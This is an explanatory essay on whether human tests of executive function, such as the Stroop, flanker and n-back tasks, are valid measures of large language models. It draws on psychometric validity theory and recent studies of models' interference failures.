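# Are human tests of executive function valid measures of large language models?

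## What are tests of executive function, and why are they given to language models?

Executive function is the set of mental processes that keep thought and action in line with a goal, especially when habit or distraction interferes. For example, a commuter who plans to stop at the chemist's on the way home has to keep the errand in mind and resist taking her usual route. Psychologists measure executive function with short laboratory tasks, such as naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. Since about 2022, researchers have also given such tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used the scores to draw conclusions about what the models can and cannot do.

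The term "executive function" comes from clinical neuropsychology, the study of patients with brain damage. Many researchers now use "cognitive control" for much the same thing, as Friedman and Robbins (2021) explain in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*. Both terms refer to a regulating process that favours goal-directed behaviour over automatic responses.

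Most current work divides executive function into three parts, following a 2000 study by the psychologist Akira Miyake and colleagues. Inhibition is suppressing a strong but wrong response or distracting information. Updating is replacing the contents of working memory, the small store of information a person is currently using, as old items stop mattering. Switching, also called shifting, is moving from one task or rule to another. Miyake's group gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each part. Scores on individual tasks were weakly correlated at best, from -0.05 to 0.34. When the group statistically extracted what the three tasks for each part had in common, the three resulting factors correlated at 0.42 to 0.63, which is high enough to suggest that they share something but too low for them to be one ability. Friedman and Robbins add that Miyake's group never meant the list to be complete.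 Other candidates include planning, monitoring one's own performance and doing two tasks at once.

### The tasks

In the Stroop task, the participant names the ink colour of a printed word and ignores what the word spells. If RED is printed in green ink, the right answer is "green". This item is incongruent because the irrelevant feature (the word) points to a different response from the relevant one (the ink colour). RED in red ink is congruent. The interference effect is the drop in speed or accuracy from congruent to incongruent items. Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Miyake's set of tasks for *Miyake Revisited* and gave them to a new group of students. They score the Stroop task in the usual way, by subtracting the median reaction time on correct congruent items from the median on correct incongruent ones.

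In the flanker task, the distraction comes from the target's neighbours rather than from the target itself. In the version that de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) used in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, the participant says "yes" if the middle letter of a row is C and "no" if it is B. The correct answer for C C C B C C C is "no", though six of the seven letters are C, the letter for "yes". Here too, the usual measure in people is reaction time. In the go/no-go task, which is simpler still, the participant presses a key for a square of one colour and does nothing for a square of another. Go items usually outnumber no-go items, so that pressing becomes a habit. The score is the share of no-go items on which the participant presses anyway.

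The n-back task tests updating. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant reports whether the current letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters G, V, g, the third letter is a match if case does not count. The hit rate *H* is the share of matches the participant reports. Answering "match" every time would give a perfect hit rate, so researchers often also measure the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of non-matches reported as matches. They combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone who cannot tell matches from non-matches scores 0, and someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms scores about 2.

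Operation span makes the participant remember one thing while working on another. In a typical item, the participant judges whether (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 and then sees the number 3, which they have to remember. They then judge another sum and see the number 5. At the end they recall "3, 5" in order, and the score is the amount recalled correctly.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards into piles by a rule they aren't told. Each card shows one or more coloured shapes, so a card with two red triangles might belong with the other pairs, the other red cards or the other triangles. Participants hear only "right" or "wrong" and have to infer the rule, which later changes without warning. Researchers count correct sorts and perseverative errors, in which the participant keeps using a rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong. According to the review *Characterizing cognitive aging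 in humans with links to animal models*, in Miyake's sample the switching factor predicted perseverative errors on this test and the updating factor predicted operation span.

The table gives typical results for healthy adults. The figures for n-back and card sorting are rough norms that de Langis and colleagues took from earlier research. The others come from human datasets that Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled for *CogBattery*, a comparison of 54 language models with people.

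| Task | Part of executive function | Usual score in people | Typical adult result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Inhibition | Extra reaction time on incongruent items | 97.6% correct on congruent items, 92.5% on incongruent |
| Flanker | Inhibition | Extra reaction time on incongruent items | Errors rise by about 6 percentage points with conflict |
| Go/no-go | Inhibition | Presses on no-go items | Presses on 21% of no-go items |
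| n-back | Updating | Accuracy, missed matches or *d′* | 98% correct at 1-back, 91% at 2-back, 75% at 3-back |
| Operation span | Updating | Items recalled in the right position | 76% of letters |
| Card sorting | Switching | Perseverative errors, accuracy | 70–80% correct |

The operation-span figure depends heavily on the version of the task. De Langis and colleagues, for example, put typical human accuracy at 53%. On the Stroop and flanker tasks, adults make so few errors that accuracy barely distinguishes one adult from another. Psychologists therefore score most interference tasks by reaction time. Adults can be reliably slower on incongruent items even when they get nearly all of them right.

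### What a language model receives

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3, which Binz and Schulz (2022) examined in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was trained on hundreds of billions of words from books and the internet. Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

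The text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each converted into a list of numbers. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, point out that a person takes in text through sight or touch, whereas a model takes it in directly, and that converting text into tokens loses information, as models' difficulties with spelling show. Many models also accept images. A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output, including the instructions, earlier items and its own earlier answers. Reasoning models, a newer type, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the context too.

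To turn a task into a prompt, a researcher writes the instructions and the first item as text and records the reply. A program then adds the reply and the next item to the context, and repeats this until the task ends. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) ran the first n-back study of a language model in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*. They told the model to answer "m" if the current letter matched the one *n* letters earlier and "-" if it did not. They then sent 24 letters, one per message, including 8 matches, and repeated this with 50 different sequences for each value of *n*. Other tasks need more conversion. Hou and colleagues used a text version of the Stroop task that replaces the ink with a written colour label and measures accuracy instead of reaction time. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so de Langis and colleagues wrote thirty variants of the prompt for each task.

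### How the practice began

Binz and Schulz started with well-known puzzles from the psychology of judgement. GPT-3 answered six of twelve correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. This resemblance to people was fragile, because reordering the options could change GPT-3's answer. In a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, it answered correctly when the cards were listed as A, K, 4, 7 but incorrectly when they were listed as 4, 7, A, K. Since GPT-3 had probably met these puzzles in its training data, Binz and Schulz moved on to experiments in which a program generates the items for each trial. None of these puzzles or experiments was a standard test of executive function. The closest was a set of three trick questions that measure whether a person overrides a quick wrong answer (if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets?).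 GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three.

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 showed several laboratory effects found in people. One was the size congruity effect, a relative of Stroop interference in which people are slower to pick the greater of two numerals if the smaller number appears in larger type. Gong and colleagues had tested working memory a few months earlier. They found that the sensitivity (*d′*) of ChatGPT (the version built on GPT-3.5) fell as *n* rose from 1 to 3, to about 1 at 3-back in most versions of the letter task. They had chosen a *d′* of 1 to mark a capacity limit, so they concluded that the model has a limit of about three items, "strikingly similar" to the human one. They also suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be alike in some respects. The decline is weak evidence for that, since very different systems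 can do worse at 3-back than at 1-back.

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) combined seven psychology experiments on learning and decision-making into a standard set, *CogBench*, and gave it to 35 models. They argued that such experiments are useful because researchers have checked them on people for decades, a program can generate new items, and the results show how a participant approaches a task as well as how well they do. For example, in a game where each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst the balloon, two versions of the same model got the same score, although one took no risks and the other risked everything.

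Tests of executive function are also attractive because they have built-in controls. A Stroop test uses the same colour names and answer format for congruent and incongruent items, so if a model does worse on the incongruent ones, the reason cannot merely be that it doesn't know the colours. Records of people's performance under the same conditions also exist, so Hou and colleagues could give their models the exact Stroop, flanker and go/no-go sequences that particular people had completed.

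The other attraction of these tests is the theory behind them. In psychologists' account of what the Stroop task isolates, reading is so practised that it runs automatically, while naming a colour requires control. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, modelled this account with two small neural networks. They penalised one network for complexity, let the other override it, and trained the pair more often on word-reading than on colour-naming. The penalised network came to respond only to the word, regardless of the ink or the instruction, and the second network overrode it when the task was to name the colour. The simulation cannot prove that human brains divide the work in this way, but it makes precise the claim that interference results from having to override a habit.

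### Executive function in definitions of general AI

The validity of these tests matters more now because researchers propose to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, against lists of human mental faculties. Two recent proposals treat executive function differently.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They split general intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each. Executive function is not one of the ten, although the Center for AI Safety's website for the definition does group the domains under headings that include "Central Executive". Its tests turn up inside other domains:

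- Card sorting counts towards on-the-spot reasoning. Fewer than 15 errors in total earns one point.
- A dual 2-back task, with one stream of images and one of sounds, counts towards working memory. A score of 85% earns one point.
- The Stroop task counts towards retrieval from long-term memory, as a check on how quickly a system names things. The interference effect has to stay under 90 milliseconds.

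For the first two, a pass counts only if it survives checks for memorisation and robustness. The Stroop criterion is odd because it treats a standard test of inhibition as a test of naming speed, and because it sets the limit in milliseconds, although an AI system's response time depends partly on its hardware and network connection.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind count executive functions as one of ten faculties. They include goal setting and maintenance, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory, which is Miyake's division with several additions. A system would take unpublished tests of each faculty and be scored, without a pass mark, by its rank among a representative sample of adults who had done the same tasks under the same conditions. Many of those tests did not yet exist, and when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the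 framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public contest to build them. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a marked weakness in any one faculty would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate the link between the faculties and practical performance.

### From a score to an ability

These uses of the tests rest on two inferences. The first is that a model has an ability if it passes the test, so a model that scores 85% on the 2-back task would have the kind of working memory that the task measures in people. The second is that a model lacks an ability if it fails the test. De Langis and colleagues make this inference when they suggest, based on low scores on card sorting and the flanker task, that poor inhibition and poor adaptation to change may be a "core deficit" of language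 models.

Both inferences need construct validity, meaning evidence and theory that support reading the score as a measure of the ability, and either can be wrong independently of the other. A model might pass the 2-back task in a way people can't, by looking up the earlier letters, which usually remain in its context. It might also have the ability but fail because it misinterpreted the instructions as asking for a different task.

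## What makes such a test valid, and does it pass in people?

A test's validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from its scores. The 1999 American testing standards, quoted in *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (Lane, 2023), tie validity to the "interpretations of test scores entailed by proposed uses of tests". The same test can therefore have good support for one use and poor support for another. For example, the Stroop and flanker tasks produce interference in almost any group of adults, but psychologists dispute whether they can show that one person has more inhibition than another.

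### A network of expected results

Researchers cannot observe inhibition directly, so they cannot check the test against it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem for all constructs, defining a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A theory of the construct links it to other constructs and to things that researchers can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called these links a nomological network. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check whether they hold.

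They give an imaginary example, a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who calls it a test of proneness to anxiety has to address the rival explanation that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also mind failing. If scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

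Differences between groups and the effects of interventions also count as evidence of validity. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score does not show that someone is weak at mathematics.

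Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a valid test needs both convergent and discriminant evidence. It should agree with different methods of measuring the same attribute (convergent), and its correlation with tests of other attributes should be low (discriminant). Their classic example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as well, at 0.31 to 0.48, with a similar subtest from a test of general mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

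Campbell and Fiske wanted different methods because a score depends on the procedure as well as on the attribute. In a 1937 study of rats, measures of hunger and thirst from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as either measure correlated with itself on retesting. Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in a different apparatus. Evidently, the apparatus accounted for much of the wheel score. If every task given to a language model is a text prompt that calls for a one-word answer, scores might similarly correlate because of the shared format.

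Schimmack (2021) argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a network of relations, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Two theories, two verdicts on a model

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items, so researchers have to check whether scores mean the same thing in one population as in another. Messick also distinguished two ways that something other than the construct being measured can distort a score, by making it too low or too high. Difficult prose in a science exam gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of science, while a famous passage in a reading test inflates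 the scores of people who already know it.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and more demanding definition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. If inhibition does not exist, the Stroop task cannot measure it, whatever the scores correlate with. Correlations are also a loose guide to what a test measures, because many attributes, such as processing speed, increase through childhood, decline in old age and go with good school marks. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to examine how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

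The two theories can lead to different conclusions from the same data when models take the test. Suppose researchers give fifty models the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks, and find that the scores correlate with one another and predict which models stick to their instructions when a long document contains irrelevant ones. For Messick, this would be substantial evidence that the scores measure resistance to distraction in models. This would hold even if models resist distraction by a process people don't have, as long as the researchers claim nothing about the process.

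By Borsboom's definition, the question would still be open. Larger models may do better at everything, in which case the scores vary with general capability and the tasks are not valid tests of inhibition. To show that the tasks are valid, researchers would need to find a process in the models that holds back the irrelevant response and show that strengthening or weakening that process changes the score.

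The theories also differ on a test that nobody has yet validated on models. Messick would say no interpretation of the scores has support yet. Borsboom and colleagues would say the test may already be valid, if the attribute exists and causes the scores, even though nobody knows that it is.

In practice the gap between Messick and Borsboom is narrower, because Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind the answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence. The choice of theory matters most for strong claims. Someone who wants to predict which model will ignore a misleading document can use Messick's approach and a good set of correlations. But de Langis and colleagues suggested that language models have a "core deficit" in inhibition. That claim is about what goes on inside a model, so it has to meet something like Borsboom's definition.

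### What the tests do well in people

Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to use the same task in *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States*. In the traits approach, a researcher condenses each person's performance into one score and compares it with other people's. In the states approach, the researcher changes the situation and compares each person's performance across situations. In one experiment that used the states approach, bilingual people ignored irrelevant material better when both of their languages were in use than when only one was.

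Researchers can also use the tasks to change how much control a person is exerting. For example, they mix congruent and incongruent Stroop or flanker items with sentences and test how the conflict affects the person's understanding of the next sentence. Salig and colleagues report that temporarily reducing healthy adults' control can make them interpret sentences more like patients with a control disorder do.

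Experiments like these provide the best support for the tests. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in eyesight, reading skill and general speed largely cancel out. Averaging over many people reduces the remaining noise, and because the researcher sets the conditions, a difference in performance between them shows cause and effect. The conclusion is only about the effect of the manipulation, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much inhibition a particular participant has.

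Comparing individuals does require that, and the first problem is what psychologists call task impurity. A person's Stroop score depends on inhibition, but also on how fluently they read, how fast they name colours and whether they prefer to be quick or careful. Suppose conflict slows everyone by 10%. A person who takes 600 milliseconds on a congruent item will have an interference effect of 60 milliseconds, and a person who takes 1,000 will have one of 100. The slower person seems to have worse inhibition, although conflict slowed both by the same proportion.

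Impurity can even make abilities look separate when they aren't. *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity* (2025), a study of children aged 7, 11 and 15, notes that researchers measure some kinds of inhibition with timed tasks and another mainly by accuracy. The apparent difference between the kinds might be a difference in processing speed. The usual remedy, as in Miyake's study, is to work with what several tasks share, which helps only if they do have something in common.

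### Why a dependable effect can rank people badly

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018), in *The reliability paradox*, tested people twice, three weeks apart, on seven well-known tasks, including the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. The retest reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82 and were low for most tasks, although the tasks' effects are among the easiest to reproduce in psychology.

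An experiment works best when everyone responds to the manipulation in much the same way, but ranking people requires them to differ. Suppose people's true interference effects average 70 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and a short test measures each person's effect with a standard error of 20. Real differences contribute a variance of 10², or 100, and error contributes 20², or 400, so the reliability is 100/500, or 0.2. A researcher who tests fifty people can be certain that the effect exists and will know its average to within a few milliseconds, but the ranking of those people will be mostly due to chance.

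Subtracting one score from another makes matters worse. Let the scores on congruent and incongruent items vary equally, with a mean reliability of *r̄* and a correlation of *r*, and let their errors be independent. If each score has a variance of 1, their difference has a total variance of 2(1 − *r*), of which 2(*r̄* − *r*) is real. The reliability of the difference is therefore:

(*r̄* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

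If scores on congruent and incongruent items each have an excellent reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.85, the difference between them, the interference effect, has a reliability of 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. People who are fast on congruent items are usually fast on incongruent ones too. Subtracting one score from the other removes this general speed, which made both scores consistent, but keeps the measurement error from each.

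Unreliable scores also make real correlations between tests harder to detect. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.4 and their true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A study needs about 29 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 194 for one of 0.2. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate at more than √0.40, or about 0.63, with any other measure, even a perfectly reliable one.

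The same task can produce different figures. A longer test has less error, and a more varied group has larger real differences between people. Changing the task between occasions also affects the figures. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* (2025) cites a study that tested children's inhibition five times between the ages of two and a half and five. Correlations between occasions ranged from −0.02 to 0.54, probably because the children did different tasks at different ages.

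### Is inhibition one trait?

Low reliability is hard to accept as the reason inhibition tasks correlate so weakly with one another. In *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?*, Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) gave young and older adults eleven established tasks, including two versions each of the Stroop and flanker tasks. The scores had good reliabilities in both age groups but still correlated only weakly. Measurement error cannot account for this pattern. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and correlate at 0.1, correcting for error raises the correlation only to 0.125.

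The best model Rey-Mermet and colleagues found had two factors, one for holding back a strong response and one for ignoring distractions, and it explained little of the variation. The older adults did worse than the young adults on the first factor but better on the second, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that inhibition in general declines with age. Rey-Mermet and colleagues concluded that the results cast doubt on whether inhibition is a measurable trait.

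Cronbach and Meehl had already written that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate, the result alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. Defenders of a common control ability have blamed both the idea and the tests.

Friedman and Miyake later revised the idea. In their newer analyses, tasks of inhibition, updating and switching all share one common factor, and the inhibition tasks have nothing further in common once that factor is taken into account. They interpret the factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to guide behaviour. On this view, inhibition is no longer a separate trait, but inhibition tasks still partly measure a general ability. This also fits with *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity*, which reports that most researchers agree that resisting distraction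 and holding back a strong response both depend on keeping the goal active.

Draheim, Tsukahara and colleagues (2021) blamed the tests. In *A toolbox approach to improving the measurement of attention control*, they replaced differences in reaction time with accuracy scores and with tasks that adjust their difficulty to the participant. The new scores were more reliable, correlated more strongly with each other and formed a clearer common factor. However, Rey-Mermet and colleagues (2019) had also measured accuracy, under time limits adjusted to each person, and still could not find a coherent factor.

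Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Oberauer (2024), in *The Meaning of Attention Control*, complains that researchers have tested whether attention control explains differences in intelligence without clearly defining it. He proposes defining it as the ability to prioritize what is relevant to one's current goals. Under that definition, many tasks can count as tests of attention control, but people who are good at one won't necessarily be good at the others.

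This evidence suggests that the tasks have a little in common, and that "keeping a goal in force" describes what they share at least as well as "inhibition" does. No single task measures it well. Psychologists who want to rank people on it therefore need several tasks and many items, and a researcher who has only a Stroop score should report it only as performance on that task.

A good score on these tasks is also weak evidence that a person manages well from day to day. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013) reviewed 20 studies that compared performance on executive-function tasks with questionnaires about everyday behaviour, such as whether a child forgets instructions or leaves things unfinished. The median correlation was 0.19, and only about a quarter of the correlations were statistically significant. In a test session, an examiner sets the goal and the person does their best for a few minutes,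 whereas the questionnaires cover how well the person usually pursues goals without such help. Toplak and colleagues don't conclude that either kind of measure is worthless.

### What has to be argued again for a model

Makers of tests for language models have begun to take up these ideas. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) and 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, of every kind of ability. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to test. For instance, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its makers should check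 how well models can produce that format on easy questions.

Lin's review focuses on psychological tests, and the evidence it requires depends on the claim. A psychologist who uses a model to sort survey answers needs to show that it sorts them accurately and consistently. One who says the model itself has a trait needs evidence of construct validity, and one who says it works as a human mind does needs evidence about its internal processes as well. Lin calls the framework "dual" because it covers both what a score means and whether an experiment supports a causal conclusion. The second question matters because wording, answer labels and software settings can accidentally differ between conditions.

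Lin doubts that human constructs apply to models as they stand. A model may endorse the statement "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that can come to harm. Lin proposes defining computational analogues, which play the same role in a theory as the human constructs but don't assume a human mechanism. This is easier for executive function than for anxiety, because psychologists already define executive function by what it does. An analogue of inhibition could be whatever stops a model from giving a strongly favoured answer when the instructions call for another. It is an open question, for both models and people, whether one process does this in every task.

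Psychologists who give these tests to people can take several things for granted that researchers have to establish for a model:

| Assumption | In healthy adults | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong response is the stronger one | Years of reading make the word hard to ignore | The word and the colour label may both arrive as text, with no obvious difference in strength |
| The test-taker knows which task to do | Practice items and an examiner expose most misunderstandings | A wrong answer may be the right answer to a different task |
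| Everything else in the test is easy | Seeing colours and pressing keys cause few errors | Reading an image or following an answer format may cause many |
| The task strains the ability | In the n-back task, earlier letters are gone | Earlier letters usually remain in the context |
| The test is unfamiliar | Most participants don't know the research | The training data may include the items, the procedure and the usual results |

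A built-in control can expose some of these problems if it covers the right alternative explanation. Lin describes a test of recognising social blunders on which the model LLaMA2-70B did better than both people and GPT-4. The model tended to assume that characters did not know the relevant facts, which happened to be the right answer. When the researchers added stories implying that a character did know, its advantage disappeared. Similarly, a model that hardly ever responds would do well on the no-go items of a go/no-go task, and its score on the go items would be needed to see why.

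Comparing a model's score with a person's also assumes measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same amount of the attribute should get the same score on average. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026) requires evidence of invariance before anyone interprets a difference between the two scores. The assumption is doubtful for the Stroop task, because accuracy misses most of the interference that adults show in their reaction times. A model that cannot take extra time over a hard item might lose more accuracy than an adult whose inhibition is no better.

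Reliability also works differently for models. A consistent ranking may be easier to obtain than with people, because researchers can give a model thousands of items and models often differ from one another far more than healthy adults do. Prompt wording, however, causes more error for models than for people. Lin cites studies in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or a new order of examples, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A thousand runs of one model all come from the same trained network, so they cannot be treated as a thousand participants. They show how that model behaves with that prompt, but are weak evidence about language models in general.

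Comparing the same test-taker under two conditions is the use of these tests with the best support in people, and it is also the easiest to apply to language models. If a model does worse on incongruent items than on congruent ones in every reasonable wording of the task, then conflicting information impairs its performance. Researchers can establish this without deciding whether the model has a trait called inhibition.

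## Do language models fail tests of interference?

The best-known failure involves long lists of colour words. Patel, Wang and Fan gave the Stroop task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024. They first summarised the experiment in *Supplementary Materials* (2025), and *PNAS Nexus* published it in June 2026 as *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*.

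Each image contained a list of one to forty words, and the model had to either read the words or name the colours they were printed in. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list. Three used colour words, which matched the print colour throughout the first kind, mismatched it throughout the second, and did some of each in the third. The fourth kind used neutral words related to offices, and the fifth used strings of the letter X. According to *Stroop effect*, from the news site heise, each string had as many Xs as a colour word has letters.

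Both models named mismatched colours well in short lists and badly in long ones. *AI fails classic attention test*, a press release from the journal PNAS Nexus, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% at 5 words to 57% at 10 and 15% at 40, while Claude's was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (2026) gives 20-word accuracies of 22% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude, and puts human accuracy at around 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour. Both models read the words without difficulty and named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly.

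In the mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan reports accuracies on "incongruent" lists of 1% for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words, and 10% for Claude at 40. These figures are probably for the mixed lists, because they are far below those that PNAS Nexus and TechRadar report for lists in which every word mismatched.

Someone guessing among ten colours would be right about one time in ten, so a score near zero means that the model was consistently giving some other answer rather than guessing. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words. In a mixed list, reading gives the right answer whenever the word matches its colour, which may be why the models did worse there than on fully mismatched lists. People's interference also grows when a list contains many congruent items, though not to this extent.

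Accuracy falls more steeply with list length than occasional lapses would explain. Suppose GPT-4o had a 3% chance at each word of starting to read, and then read the rest of the list. On a fully mismatched list, every word it read would be an error, so its expected accuracy would be 91% at 5 words, 85% at 10 and 57% at 40. Its actual accuracy was also 91% at 5 words, but 57% at 10 and 15% at 40. A longer list apparently makes the model more likely to read from early on, rather than just giving it more chances to slip. Accuracy at each position in the list would show whether the model drops the instruction midway or hardly follows it at all.

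### What the control lists rule out

Matching lists, in which each word names the colour it is printed in, are a poor control because a model can get every answer right by reading the words instead of naming the colours.

The X strings are more useful because they show that GPT-4o and Claude could see the colours, keep their place in a long list and write out a long series of answers. If small print or losing count had caused the errors on mismatched colour words, it should have caused errors on the X strings too. Both models also did better on neutral words than on mismatched colour words, so a word has to compete with the answer, not just be legible, to disrupt colour naming.

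However, neither control contains a plausible wrong answer. A model that took the instruction to mean "say the colours in this list" could reasonably read out RED, BLUE, GREEN, but with strings of Xs it could report only the print colours. It would then score perfectly on the X strings and badly on the mismatched words, even if its inhibition were not weak. The results would look the same if a colour word weakened the information about print colour while the model was still processing the image. Patel and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to suppress reading, which fits the data, but comparison with the X strings can't distinguish that explanation from the other two.

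In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as calling the newer versions of GPT and Claude only "slight" improvements, although GPT-5 could solve the task perfectly by writing and running code. In June 2026 some readers objected that the main experiment used outdated models. The September 2025 test only partly addresses this objection, because the three models it covered are now more than a year old.

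### Is the weakness built into the architecture?

Patel and colleagues draw a conclusion about a whole class of systems. Their abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints, calls transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in its capacity to resolve conflict across long contexts. The transformer is the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation, called attention, updates the representation of each token with information from other tokens in the context. The network gives each token *i* a relevance score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

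*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, and none is exactly zero.

Patel told Dolan that people have a mechanism for "top-down modulation", in which a goal sets priorities from the outset and inhibits the habitual response. He argues that transformers lack this mechanism. Attention can give the word less weight, but it imposes only a "soft constraint" on reading. According to the abstract, the models also fail to increase control as interference rises.

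The formula makes a length effect plausible. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 4 and all the others have a score of 0. The relevant token receives 93% of the weight among five tokens but only 58% among forty, because the other 39 small weights add up. But the score of 4 is arbitrary, and training can produce higher scores. With a score of 8, the relevant token would still receive 99% of the weight among forty, so the formula doesn't fix a list length at which the network must start reading. Attention can also pass on information that makes an answer less likely, so a transformer can suppress a response as well as neglect it.

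The results suggest that the explanation isn't purely architectural. Forty strings of Xs should dilute attention about as much as forty words, yet the models handled them. At 20 mismatched words, Claude scored 76% and GPT-4o 22%, although both are transformers. Their shared general design can't explain that difference of 54 percentage points, which may come from something like the training data or the way each system processes images.

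To show that an architecture can't do something, researchers need a mathematical proof or failures that persist across sizes, training methods and kinds of data. Tests of five commercial models can't provide this evidence, because the models' developers chose the training for other purposes. A single transformer that names the colours reliably would refute a strict claim of impossibility.

Patel doesn't make the strict claim. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," he told Dolan, and he expects that more training data would probably let models handle even longer lists. He would regard that as control learned for one task through exposure, not the general control that people have. This position is easier to defend, but it makes the Stroop score less important. If a high score wouldn't prove general control, a low one may show only that a model has had little practice at naming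 the colours of words. To test for general control, researchers would need to train a model on one kind of conflict and see whether it then copes better with kinds it hasn't practised.

Patel also says that few tasks involve a habit that conflicts so strongly with the instruction, which he thinks makes the Stroop task good at exposing the weakness. For the same reason, we might expect models to have less trouble on tasks where the habit of giving the wrong response is weaker.

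### Fifty-four models on a text version

*CogBattery*, by Hou and colleagues, compares many more models, but not the commercial ones that Patel's group tested. Its 54 models come from 23 families, such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and have between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. All are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained network. Hou and colleagues converted 13 psychological tasks into text.

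Hou and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each step and set the software to choose the most probable output. Of the 54 models, three were reasoning models and the rest answered directly. Models from one family tend to behave alike, so the researchers calculated their 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling whole families. The intervals reflect how much the average depends on which families were included.

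In a version of the Stroop task that replaced the ink with a written label, language models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent items to 55.5% on incongruent ones. This drop of 37 percentage points was 32 points larger than the 5-point drop in people, with an interval from about 25 to 45. Every model family had a larger drop than people did.

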